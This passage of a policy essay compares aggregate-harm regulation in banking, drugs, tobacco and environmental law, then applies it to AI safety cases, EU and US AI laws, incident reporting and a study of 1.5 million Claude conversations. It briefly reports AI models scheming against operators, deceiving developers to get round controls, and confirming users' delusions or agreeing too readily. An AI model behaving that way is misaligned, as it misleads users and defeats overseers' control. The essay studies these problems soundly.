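Rules for individual banks also don't cover the risk that similar banks will fail together, which is a correlation harm. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is about one in 40 million. If all ten have made the same loans and would fail together, the chance is one in 100. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would rate them the same in both cases.

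Crockett's alternative, the macro-prudential approach, puts the boundary around the financial system. He compares the system to an investor's portfolio, in which the overall result matters more than any one share. On this view, regulators can let a bank fail occasionally, and trying to prevent every failure would overprotect banks. Regulators should worry about many banks failing together, because that harms the whole economy. Crockett cites IMF estimates that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases in 15 years.

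Borio (2010), in *Implementing a macroprudential framework*, warns against watching only the biggest banks, because many small banks with similar loans can be as dangerous as one large bank. He says the largest American banks did not generate the turmoil in the Great Depression.

### From a limit on the system to a duty on each bank

Under Borio's approach, the regulator first decides how safe the whole system should be, then works out what each bank has to do. Persaud describes a rule he proposed with the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a committee of regulators and central bankers would forecast how fast the banks' total assets could grow without pushing inflation above its target. If the forecast were between 7.5% and 12.5% a year, a bank whose own assets grew by 25%, twice the upper figure, might have to hold capital worth 16% of its assets instead of 8%, with riskier assets counting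 for more. The bank wouldn't need to know what its competitors were doing, because the committee would already have taken them into account.

The countercyclical capital buffer, which international banking supervisors adopted in 2010 as part of the Basel III rules, works in a similar way. Each country's regulator compares the ratio of private credit to GDP with its long-run trend. The standard guide sets the buffer at zero until the ratio is two percentage points above trend, and at its usual maximum of 2.5% once the gap reaches ten points. In between,

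buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If the gap is six points, the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted loans in that country must hold an extra £1.25 billion of capital. A bank with half as much lending there holds half as much extra capital for it. National regulators can depart from the guide, and they can lower the buffer in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

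The early results were mixed. Borio distinguishes between making banks strong enough to survive a crash and slowing the boom that leads to one. Spain required banks to set aside more money in good times against future bad loans. Borio thinks this made Spanish banks more resilient but did little to slow the country's credit boom. Banks make large profits in a boom, so extra capital is cheap just when regulators want its cost to discourage lending. Limits on mortgage size relative to the value of the house may work better, though banks and borrowers find ways around all such rules.

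The buffer is also hard to calibrate. Borio points out that the ratio of credit to GDP gives good warning of a boom but often starts to fall only after banks are in trouble. This is partly because GDP can fall faster than credit in a recession. If credit is 150 and GDP is 100, the ratio is 150%. If credit then falls by 2% to 147 and GDP falls by 4% to 96, the ratio rises to 153%. A regulator who followed the ratio mechanically would therefore keep the buffer high during the recession.

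Measures based on market prices help show how much each bank contributes to the system's risk, but they make the system look safest at the top of a boom, when prices and confidence are high. Borio doubts that any one measure could be both the best early warning and the best sign that trouble has arrived, so he expects regulators to need some discretion.

Giving supervisors discretion brings politics into the decision. Persaud says almost everyone wants a boom to last, including the politicians who might win an election during it, so he prefers simple rules that supervisors can't easily put off applying. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, was among those who objected that it is very hard to know when a boom is under way. Persaud replies that a regulator would need to know this precisely to abolish booms, but can moderate them with a much rougher measure. This is a reasonable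 answer for a rule that makes banks hold somewhat more capital, since a mistake would reduce lending somewhat and do little other harm. It would be weaker for a rule that stopped banks lending altogether.

### A painkiller with a hidden risk

In medicine, the natural unit is one patient and one doctor. Suppose 1% of patients of a certain age have a heart attack each year, and a new painkiller doubles the risk. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug will see about one heart attack a year instead of one every two years, and won't be able to tell whether the drug caused it. If a million people take the drug, it causes 10,000 extra heart attacks a year.

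Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, is a similar case. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that long-term users had nearly twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke. David Graham, an FDA scientist, linked the drug to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

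Leveson uses the case to show how STPA applies to a social system. The goal is to provide safe and effective medicines that improve the population's long-term health. There are two losses to avoid, which are that patients get a treatment that harms them and that patients don't get a treatment they need. From these come three hazards:

- The public is exposed to an unsafe drug.
- People take drugs unsafely.
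- Patients do not get an effective treatment they require.

Counting lack of treatment as a hazard changes the analysis because doing nothing is no longer safe. Engineers can usually prevent an accidental missile launch by doing nothing, but a drug regulator that approves nothing to avoid the risk from unsafe drugs will let people die for lack of treatment.

This list uses the word "unsafe", the kind of word the *STPA Handbook* later told analysts to avoid. Leveson makes the term more specific by listing ways each hazard can arise. For example, the label may not correctly describe the conditions for safe use, or the authorities may fail to respond after an approved drug turns out to be dangerous. These are faults in how a whole country handles a drug, and a single patient's records would not be enough to identify them.

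### Who was supposed to stop it

The next step is to work out who controls what. Leveson's diagram of American drug safety includes Congress, the FDA, drug companies, researchers, medical journals, insurers, doctors and patients. Leveson reports that a researcher, Couturier, checked that someone was responsible for each safety requirement.

He found no obvious gaps, and several groups often had the same job. The FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all supposed to watch for harmful side effects. This overlap can be useful if they share what they know, but each may also assume that another is doing the work. Inside the FDA, the office that monitored side effects could recommend withdrawing a drug, but only the office that had approved the drug could require it. The approving office had a reason to hesitate, because a withdrawal would damage its reputation.

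Information about Vioxx was also slow to reach the people who needed it. In March 2000, Merck announced that Vioxx had been gentler on the digestive system than naproxen, an older painkiller, in a trial, but that patients taking Vioxx had twice the risk of cardiovascular problems. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The published results left out three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients, which Merck said had happened after the trial ended. In April 2002, the FDA required the label to mention a possible link to cardiovascular problems, but it never ordered a placebo-controlled trial to test it. The withdrawal resulted from a trial that Merck had started to see whether Vioxx could also prevent growths in the bowel.

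Couturier drew the pressures on doctors as two feedback loops. In the first, more prescriptions bring in more money, which pays for more advertising, which leads to more prescriptions. Merck spent over $100 million a year advertising Vioxx directly to the public. In the second, more prescriptions lead to more reported side effects, and doctors become more cautious. The second loop should restrain the first, but it acted too slowly. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone discovered the severe side effects.

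In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power and more duties. Couturier thought most of the changes were useful and a few might be counterproductive. He mainly criticized Congress for drawing the boundary around the FDA alone. The changes left the commercial pressures on doctors and companies much as they were, and he expected those pressures to undermine the reforms. His own recommendations covered nearly every part of the system.

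Couturier's analysis is good evidence that hazard analysis can represent a harm to a whole population, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented the harm, because he did the work after the withdrawal, when everyone knew what to look for. The heart attacks were also an additive harm, which is the easiest kind for hazard methods to handle. The feedback between sales, advertising and prescribing was harder to analyze.

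### People who never took the drug

Regulators usually weigh a new medicine's benefits and risks for the patients who take it. For opioid painkillers, this leaves out many of the people affected, because a patient's relatives may take the leftover pills or someone may sell them. In *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), a report the FDA requested, the National Academies advised the agency to consider effects on the public as well as on patients when it makes decisions about opioids. These include effects on people in the same household and on the market for illegal drugs.

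The maker of Opana ER, a long-acting opioid, changed the pill to make it harder to crush and snort. Some people injected it instead, and there were outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C among them. In June 2017 the FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug because of the harm from abuse, even though patients who took it as directed could still benefit.

The wider test can also count against a restriction. If the FDA removes an opioid, some users may switch to heroin, and some patients may be left in pain. Regulators usually know much less about what people would do without a drug than about the drug itself.

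US law goes further for tobacco. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must generally show that doing so would be appropriate for protecting public health. The FDA must consider the risks and benefits "to the population as a whole", including people who don't use tobacco. It must also consider whether the product would make current users more or less likely to quit and non-users more or less likely to start.

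Suppose smoking does one unit of harm to each smoker, and a new e-cigarette does a tenth as much. If 100,000 smokers switch to it, they avoid 90,000 units. If 500,000 people who never smoked also take it up, they suffer 50,000 units, so the population is still better off by 40,000. But if one in ten of these new users later moves on to ordinary cigarettes, those 50,000 people suffer another 0.9 units each, or 45,000 in total. The product then does 5,000 units more harm than good, although the device itself hasn't changed.

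Laboratory tests of the e-cigarette can't settle this, because the answer depends on how many people start, switch and quit. The law therefore requires the company to provide the evidence. The FDA has refused applications for more than a million flavoured e-cigarette products, often because the companies hadn't shown that the benefit to adult smokers would outweigh the risk to young people. Enforcement has been less successful, and shops have continued to sell many products that the FDA never authorised.

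### Small effects on the same place

Environmental law has the clearest description of an aggregate harm. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency that looked at one project at a time could miss the combined effect of many. Suppose 50 developers each ask to fill two acres of a 1,000-acre marsh. Each would remove 0.2% of the marsh, which may not matter, but together they would remove 10%.

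Rules issued in 1978 required agencies to consider cumulative impacts. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), these could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over a period of time. An agency had to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, no matter who was responsible. The population therefore included every project that affected the same place, such as a marsh.

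But the 1978 rules contained no limit. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) emphasises that NEPA requires agencies to consider environmental effects but doesn't require any particular result. An agency could find that a tenth of the marsh would disappear, report this accurately, and still approve the fiftieth project. The duty might still do some good, because officials or the public may object once they know the total. But because nobody has decided how much loss is acceptable, there is no allowance to divide among developers.

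### What is left of cumulative effects

The first Trump administration repealed the definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that had issued the rules, removed all of them, and it made the removal final in January 2026. The council reasoned that it might never have had the power to bind other agencies without a 1977 presidential order, which President Trump had revoked.

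Agencies still had their own NEPA rules, but many soon cut those back too. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, seven departments and commissions amended their rules in July 2025, and several replaced most of their rules with non-binding guidance. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Department of the Interior's final rule of February 2026 removed the department's requirement to analyse cumulative impacts.

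The Supreme Court narrowed the boundary in a different way in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided 8–0 in May 2025. The case concerned a proposed railway from the oil-producing Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal board that approved the railway for not properly studying the effects of extra drilling at one end and refining at the other. The Supreme Court disagreed. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its control.

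Part of the old duty to analyze cumulative effects survives. NEPA is still in force, and the Court did not specifically address cumulative effects. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on permits, reviewed 44 later court decisions and found that agencies had won more than 80% of the cases. Agencies can still lose if they leave out obviously adjacent projects or skip the cumulative analysis altogether. But those cases mostly concern agency decisions made under the old rules, and WilmerHale expects the risk to decline as courts begin to apply the new ones.

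There are sensible reasons for a narrower boundary. Environmental reviews had become long and slow, partly because agencies feared losing in court, and a railway board can't regulate oil wells. The Court's reasoning resembles the *STPA Handbook*'s advice about control and has the same weakness when there are many decision-makers. If the railway board leaves out the wells, and the agencies that license the wells leave out the railway, each study can be accurate while nobody adds up the effects. *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026) argues that the Court now asks which effects fall within an agency's jurisdiction instead of which ones the agency can foresee.

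US law on acid rain took a different approach, one far more demanding than a duty to describe the damage. In 1990 Congress limited sulphur dioxide from the country's power plants to about 9 million tons a year in the long run. The Environmental Protection Agency issued allowances worth one ton each. Every plant had to measure its emissions and hold enough allowances to cover them, and a plant that cut its emissions could sell the allowances it no longer needed. Emissions from the plants fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, partly because of cheaper low-sulphur coal and later regulations.

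### What the working cases share

The rules that do most to control an aggregate harm have four parts: a quantity that regulators can measure, a limit on that quantity, a body with authority over the people who contribute to it, and a duty for each contributor that follows from the limit.

| Problem | What someone measures | Limit | Authority | Individual duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit booms | Credit compared with GDP | A gap above trend that triggers the buffer | National bank regulators | Each bank holds extra capital |
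| Acid rain | Tons of sulphur dioxide | About 9 million a year | Environmental Protection Agency | Each plant holds an allowance per ton |
| New tobacco products | Likely effect on users and non-users | Sale must protect public health overall | FDA | Each company provides evidence before selling |
| Cumulative effects under the 1978 rules | Whatever effects the agency studies | None | Courts, over the quality of the study | Each agency describes the effects |

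Regulators set the limit on credit at figures that seemed useful and kept the power to change them. Like a speed limit, it doesn't mark the exact point at which harm begins. This approach partly answers the objection that a hazard needs a known safe level, but only where regulators have reason to think that more of the measured quantity makes the harm worse. Banking supervisors had evidence from past crises that fast credit growth often came before a crash.

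Each company should also be able to meet a good individual duty using its own records. A power plant can count the tons it emits and the allowances it holds without knowing about other plants. The duty needn't be a fixed share. Banks can lend as much as they like if they hold the extra capital, and a tobacco company can't sell a new product until the FDA authorizes it.

The weakest part is often the regulator's authority. Borio calls deciding which firms the rules should cover one of the toughest questions in finance, because lending can move from banks to companies outside the rules. Crockett adds that some of the useful powers belong to bodies with other jobs, such as tax authorities and accounting standard-setters. The railway board in Utah had a similar problem, since it could approve the track but had no authority over the oil wells.

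## Who could draw a population boundary for AI, and what they could measure

The US programme against acid rain had an agency with authority over every large power plant, and each plant could measure its own emissions. Nobody has a comparable combination of authority and data for AI assistants. An AI company can change its own product but not its competitors', and a government has wider powers but few records of how people use the products. A wider boundary covers more of an aggregate harm, but whoever has authority over it usually knows less about individual uses.

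### Three possible boundaries

Whoever draws the boundary also has to find a duty holder, meaning the person or body that must show that the system is safe and has the power to change it. Three boundaries are plausible:

| Boundary | Possible duty holder | What it could measure | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users of one provider | The provider | Its own conversations, but little of what users do afterwards | Defaults, memory, variety of answers, access |
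| All users of similar models | A regulator with authority over several providers | Figures that providers report, and models' answers to test questions | Rules for every provider it covers |
| A whole society | A government, with schools and professional bodies | Exam results, licensing tests and surveys, including of people who don't use AI | Education, licensing, emergency cover |

A single provider is the easiest duty holder to identify. If it makes its assistant ask learners to try a step before helping them, all its users get the change at once. The provider can count how many accountants ask for a finished tax return, but not how many could still prepare one without help or how many also use a competitor's assistant.

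Whoever draws a boundary around similar models has to decide how similar they must be. For correlation harm, the test is whether the models tend to fail together. Suppose a tester gives two models the same 1,000 questions and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about two or three of the same questions. If both are wrong on the same 40, switching to the second model gives little protection against the first one's mistakes, and the users of both belong inside one boundary. The tester can measure this without access to anyone's private conversations.

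Two rival models have no natural duty holder in common. When many products run on one model, its developer is a better candidate, but the developer and its customers may not share what they know with each other. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model that customers could use in their own safety cases.

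A government can measure things that no provider can, such as whether exam results are falling among students who don't use AI as well as among those who do. But its figures often arrive a year or more late, and several ministries may each control part of the problem. For a particular skill, a professional body may be the better duty holder.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is responsible for 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by asking who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. One company may be responsible in all three senses for a flaw in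 its own assistant. If five companies' assistants cause a harm together, each company may have an obligation to help, but none can prevent the harm alone. The survey reports expert opinion and doesn't establish who should coordinate the companies.

### What published safety cases leave out

Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly concern catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues limit their guidance to catastrophic risks because companies' safety frameworks focus on them, though they say safety cases could address other risks. Their examples of catastrophes include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and serious disruption of the social and political order. A slow convergence of opinion could conceivably disrupt the political order, but their sample objective concerns the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more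 people.

Their sample safety case covers a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its evidence comes mainly from tests for dangerous capabilities, and the results don't depend on how many people use the model. The developer must write a new safety case if extra training or better tools and prompts might have made the model more capable than the existing case allowed for, but not if the number of users grows tenfold.

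Google DeepMind's published safety case is about whether a model can scheme against the people who run it. That too is a question about the model, and the developer can investigate it before anyone outside the company uses the product.

Timing is a further difficulty. Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a model. Engineers in aviation and the nuclear industry start a safety case early in development and revise it until the system goes out of service. Continued revision matters for aggregate harms because much of the evidence, such as users losing skills, appears only after release.

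The omission isn't due to a general failure to notice these harms. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept a chapter on human autonomy. They count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary. A company can therefore usually choose which harms its safety case covers.

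### What a developer could do about the gap

A developer could exclude aggregate harms openly. It might write in the scope of its safety case, "This case does not cover effects on users' skills or on the variety of their writing and opinions." This takes almost no effort, and customers and regulators would know what the developer hadn't checked. If the safety case didn't mention skills, they couldn't tell whether the developer thought the effect was small or had never considered it. But if every developer adds the same sentence, nobody is preventing the harm, even though it is well documented.

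A more ambitious developer could make a claim about its whole user base, such as "Regular users do no worse unaided at this task than similar people who don't use the assistant." The claim would need new evidence every year, so the safety case would have to continue after release, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. Such claims suit harms that happen mostly within one product better than they suit convergence across several companies' products, where a developer could meet its own target while overall convergence got worse.

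When several companies cause a harm together, as in the example of the accountants with five different assistants, the developer could pass the claim to a regulator. Each developer would report its own figures, and the regulator would add them up and give each company a share. This works only if a regulator has accepted the job. If a safety case assumes that someone else is controlling a hazard, that assumption needs evidence like any other. Without that evidence, the developer has excluded the harm while appearing to have dealt with it.

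### European law

The EU's AI Act comes close to describing aggregate harm. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' "reach", or from negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. A model's reach depends on how many people and businesses use it, so small effects on many users could in principle add up to a systemic risk. But the definition may exclude harms that less advanced models could also cause. If an older, weaker chatbot would erode students' skills just as much, the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced models.

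The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. Companies that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, so a signatory could add loss of skill to its list. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act recognises that effects can spread at scale but gives no method for detecting a pattern across many incidents.

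The Digital Services Act, another EU law, already draws a boundary around all the users of one provider. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess every year how their services could harm society, including effects on elections and public debate, public health, children, and mental well-being. They must also take reasonable measures against the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. By contrast, the 1978 American environmental rules required agencies only to study cumulative effects.

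But the Digital Services Act sets no numerical limit on any of these harms, and each company assesses its own service. The Act also applies most clearly to services that host other people's posts or search the web, and less clearly to a chatbot that only writes its own answers.

### "A single incident" in American law

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of frontier models, is narrower. The text CounselStack publishes defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with making certain weapons.

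Suppose AI agents steal $5,000 from each of 220,000 people in separate thefts over a year. The thefts total $1.1 billion, more than the law's figure, but each one is only $5,000. A court might treat them as a single incident if they were part of one coordinated campaign, but it would have much more trouble doing so if thousands of unconnected criminals happened to use the same model.

The reporting rules have the same problem with slow harms. According to CounselStack, a report of a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services must include the date of the incident. A profession's loss of a skill over ten years has no such date. Bills published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly also define catastrophic risk using the words "single incident".

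So does the main bipartisan bill in Congress, in its July version, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July and the House referred it to two committees. The bill gives bigger developers more duties and measures their size in money. According to the sponsors' summary, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the top tier is for companies with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The Digital Services Act's test of 45 million users is a better guide to aggregate harm, since a company could spend heavily on a model that few people use.

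The bill requires less proof of harm than some other rules. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, or the developer loses control of a model. However, these are early warnings of a sudden catastrophe, and none would reveal a gradual change in users.

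According to Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the FRONTIER Act had been revised by 4 December 2026 and was one of three major federal proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Such a regulator would be well placed to add up figures from several companies, but the July definition of catastrophic risk would give it little reason to. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a broader aim in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (October 2026), which refers to "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". That could include cumulative harms, but the document only outlines principles, so it doesn't define which harms would count or who would measure them.

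### Judging incidents one at a time

Gomez and colleagues tested how well rules for reporting AI incidents work. They compared laws as of April 2026 with rules from finance, public health and other fields, and wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" (which calls for sharing information or offering support) and three as "discard".

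The criteria worked well for incidents such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, which had a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI. They worked less well for cumulative harm. In one case, thousands of unconnected people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In another, large numbers of ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health emergency. Each image or conversation might rate as only moderately severe, so a regulator who assessed them one at a time would escalate none of them. Gomez and colleagues find that existing AI incident frameworks assess incidents individually.

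Their own criteria caught both cases by grouping incidents with a shared cause. The paper is not entirely consistent about how this worked. It says that grouping raised the severity enough to trigger escalation, but also that neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm on its numerical scale. Both had moderate scores in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine them. Adding up harm across many users is therefore not enough if the scale also requires one kind of harm to be severe.

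Gomez and colleagues took the idea of grouping from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms.

| Rule | Examples of what makes an incident reportable or serious | Adds related incidents together? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to a person's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | No |
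| DORA | More than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, or over 24 hours of disruption | Yes, if they have the same root cause |

Suppose a software fault stops 4,000 of a bank's clients from making payments one day, and a different 4,000 each day for a month. Each day's failure affects far fewer than 100,000 clients, but the month's total is 120,000. DORA requires the bank to count these failures together because they have the same cause.

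Finding a shared cause is harder with AI. A bank's engineers can locate the faulty line of code, but when the cause is a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily with its users, the company may not be able to trace that tendency to any one decision. Gomez and colleagues let assessors group incidents by a shared technical fault, a shared capability or a shared context. An assessor who interpreted "context" broadly enough could put almost every complaint about chatbots in one group.

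Incident databases have a similar gap. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 reported incidents from two databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. Li and colleagues warn that harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of human creativity, are therefore unlikely to appear. The small number of such reports is weak evidence that these harms are rare.

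### Standing conditions and tolerances

Even a rule that groups incidents works only when harm occurs as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing, low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation, and a gradual decline in the reliability of information. Regulators will learn to ignore the constant alerts if such harms count as incidents, and will never respond to the harms if they don't.

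Banks have a way of dealing with this. They always lose some money to fraud, so they don't report an emergency every time someone steals a card. They compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI, in three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm, so that companies count the same things.
2. Measure the rates continuously. Companies currently publish occasional research.
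3. Set tolerances, such as a sudden rise above the baseline or an increase that lasts for several months.

The paper itself illustrates the need for agreed categories. It describes OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users as covering psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI counted suicidal thoughts separately.

A tolerance also helps with writing hazards. "Users are too dependent" is vague, but "the rate of severe dependence is more than a fifth above its 2026 level" describes a measurable state of the whole service. Analysts can use this definition without knowing exactly when dependence becomes dangerous, but they have to justify 2026 as the baseline, since a tolerance like this treats the harm in that year as normal.

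The choice of baseline can also hide slow changes, which aggregate harms tend to involve. Suppose a rate grows by 2% a month. A rule that compares each month with the previous one and raises an alarm at an increase of 10% will never raise one, although the rate doubles in three years. If the rule used the first month as a fixed baseline, it would raise an alarm after five months.

A rate also doesn't measure the total number of people harmed. If an assistant's users double while the rate of harm stays the same, twice as many people suffer harm. DORA's thresholds account for this by including both a share and an absolute number of clients, and a rule for AI could do the same.

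Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently. They also expect that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection and probably figures from several developers. They make a good case that event-based rules miss standing conditions, but nobody has tested whether tolerances would detect those conditions in time.

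### Measuring 1.5 million conversations

The most detailed example of what one provider can measure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment.

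A conversation rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation in which the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about being followed would be rated as having severe potential for distorting reality.

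| What they measured | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | About 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045–0.052%) | About 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (0.016–0.021%) | About 270 |

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, at about 8%. Software development made up about 40% of all use but had a rate below 1%. The overall average would therefore fall if more programmers joined, even if nothing improved for people asking about relationships. A provider that sets a tolerance should set one for each subject.

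These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's perception of reality. Like OpenAI's count of users who show signs of a mental health emergency, this figure is not yet an estimate of harm.

A sample this large gives a count precise enough for monitoring. Chance would typically move the count of 1,140 by about 34 from one week to the next, so a rise of a tenth, or 114 conversations, would probably be noticeable. The classifier is a bigger source of error. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and that figure includes any conversation the classifier rated "severe" and the human rated "moderate". False alarms can also greatly inflate the count of a rare condition. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary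 conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for 750 of the 1,140. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not high-precision estimates.

The measured effects on users, by contrast, are probably too low. The researchers could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who lost a friend by sending a message Claude had drafted, but never returned to the conversation to say so, would not appear in the figures.

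Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend, using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. Gomez and colleagues cite this rise as if it came from the 1.5 million conversations, but that sample covers only one week and can't show a trend. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and the kinds of people who rate them may have changed over the year. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The rise happened within high-risk subjects too, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it.

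Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. A provider that relied on such ratings to improve its assistant could make disempowerment worse, which is a reason to measure it separately.

The study doesn't measure most of the aggregate harms discussed so far. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to understand the world or act on their values. They compare harmless losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. They didn't test whether users' opinions were becoming more alike. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a harm that built up in one person over many weeks.

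### Objections to monitoring a population

Counts of worrying conversations don't show whether AI caused the worry, and once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can't find similar people who don't.

A provider can still compare versions of its own product. It could randomly give half of a group of schools an assistant that asks pupils to try a problem first, give the other half the ordinary assistant, and then test all the pupils without AI. It should assign whole schools because classmates share answers. This would measure the effect of something the provider can change, though not the total effect of AI on learning. Monitoring whether a harm stays within a tolerance requires even less evidence, because a sudden rise in the harm is a reason to investigate before anyone knows the cause.

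Another objection is that people use several assistants, so no provider can work out its own share of the effect. The total is also uncertain, because if two providers each report 60,000 users with signs of severe dependence, the number of people could be from 60,000 to 120,000, depending on how many appear in both counts. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions so that other companies can make comparable measurements, but shared definitions would not prevent double counting. A regulator could get a better total by surveying people instead of adding up accounts. It could then set the same duty for every provider without deciding how much of the harm each had caused, as banking regulators do with capital requirements.

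Better measurements make privacy harder to protect. Sharma and colleagues used automated tools that group similar conversations and summarize them without identifying anyone, and they say privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. To detect a slow change in someone, a provider would have to link months of that person's conversations, which may cover their health, their marriage and their doubts about their employer.

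Differential privacy could further protect the published totals by adding random noise to them. With ε at 0.1, the noise would typically change the count of 1,140 by about ten, which is too little to spoil the statistics. But it would not stop the provider itself from misusing the conversations. The best available way to measure changes over months may be to follow a panel of volunteers, though they may not be typical.

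Cha (2026) also points out, in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, that two people from the same group can disagree about whether an answer harmed them, and that one person's view can change. Someone might at first like an assistant's suggestions of dishes from their own culture and later find them stereotyped. A company could try to learn each user's view, but that would take more of their data and time, and Cha argues that the burden would fall most heavily on minorities. Cha would rather give users and communities ways to say what harms them as they use the system. Their reports could reveal harms that fixed categories miss, but changing categories make it hard to compare years. A regulator might keep a few fixed measures to track the trend and use the reports to decide what to add.

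The most serious objection is that whoever counts distorted beliefs has to decide which beliefs are distorted, and this could give them power over what people believe. One of Sharma and colleagues' examples of severe distortion is an assistant that tells a user they are right about a government plot. The user's belief would usually be a delusion, but governments have sometimes plotted, and a government that oversaw the measurements would have an interest in how the classifier treated such claims. A company could likewise be tempted to classify criticism of itself as a false belief.

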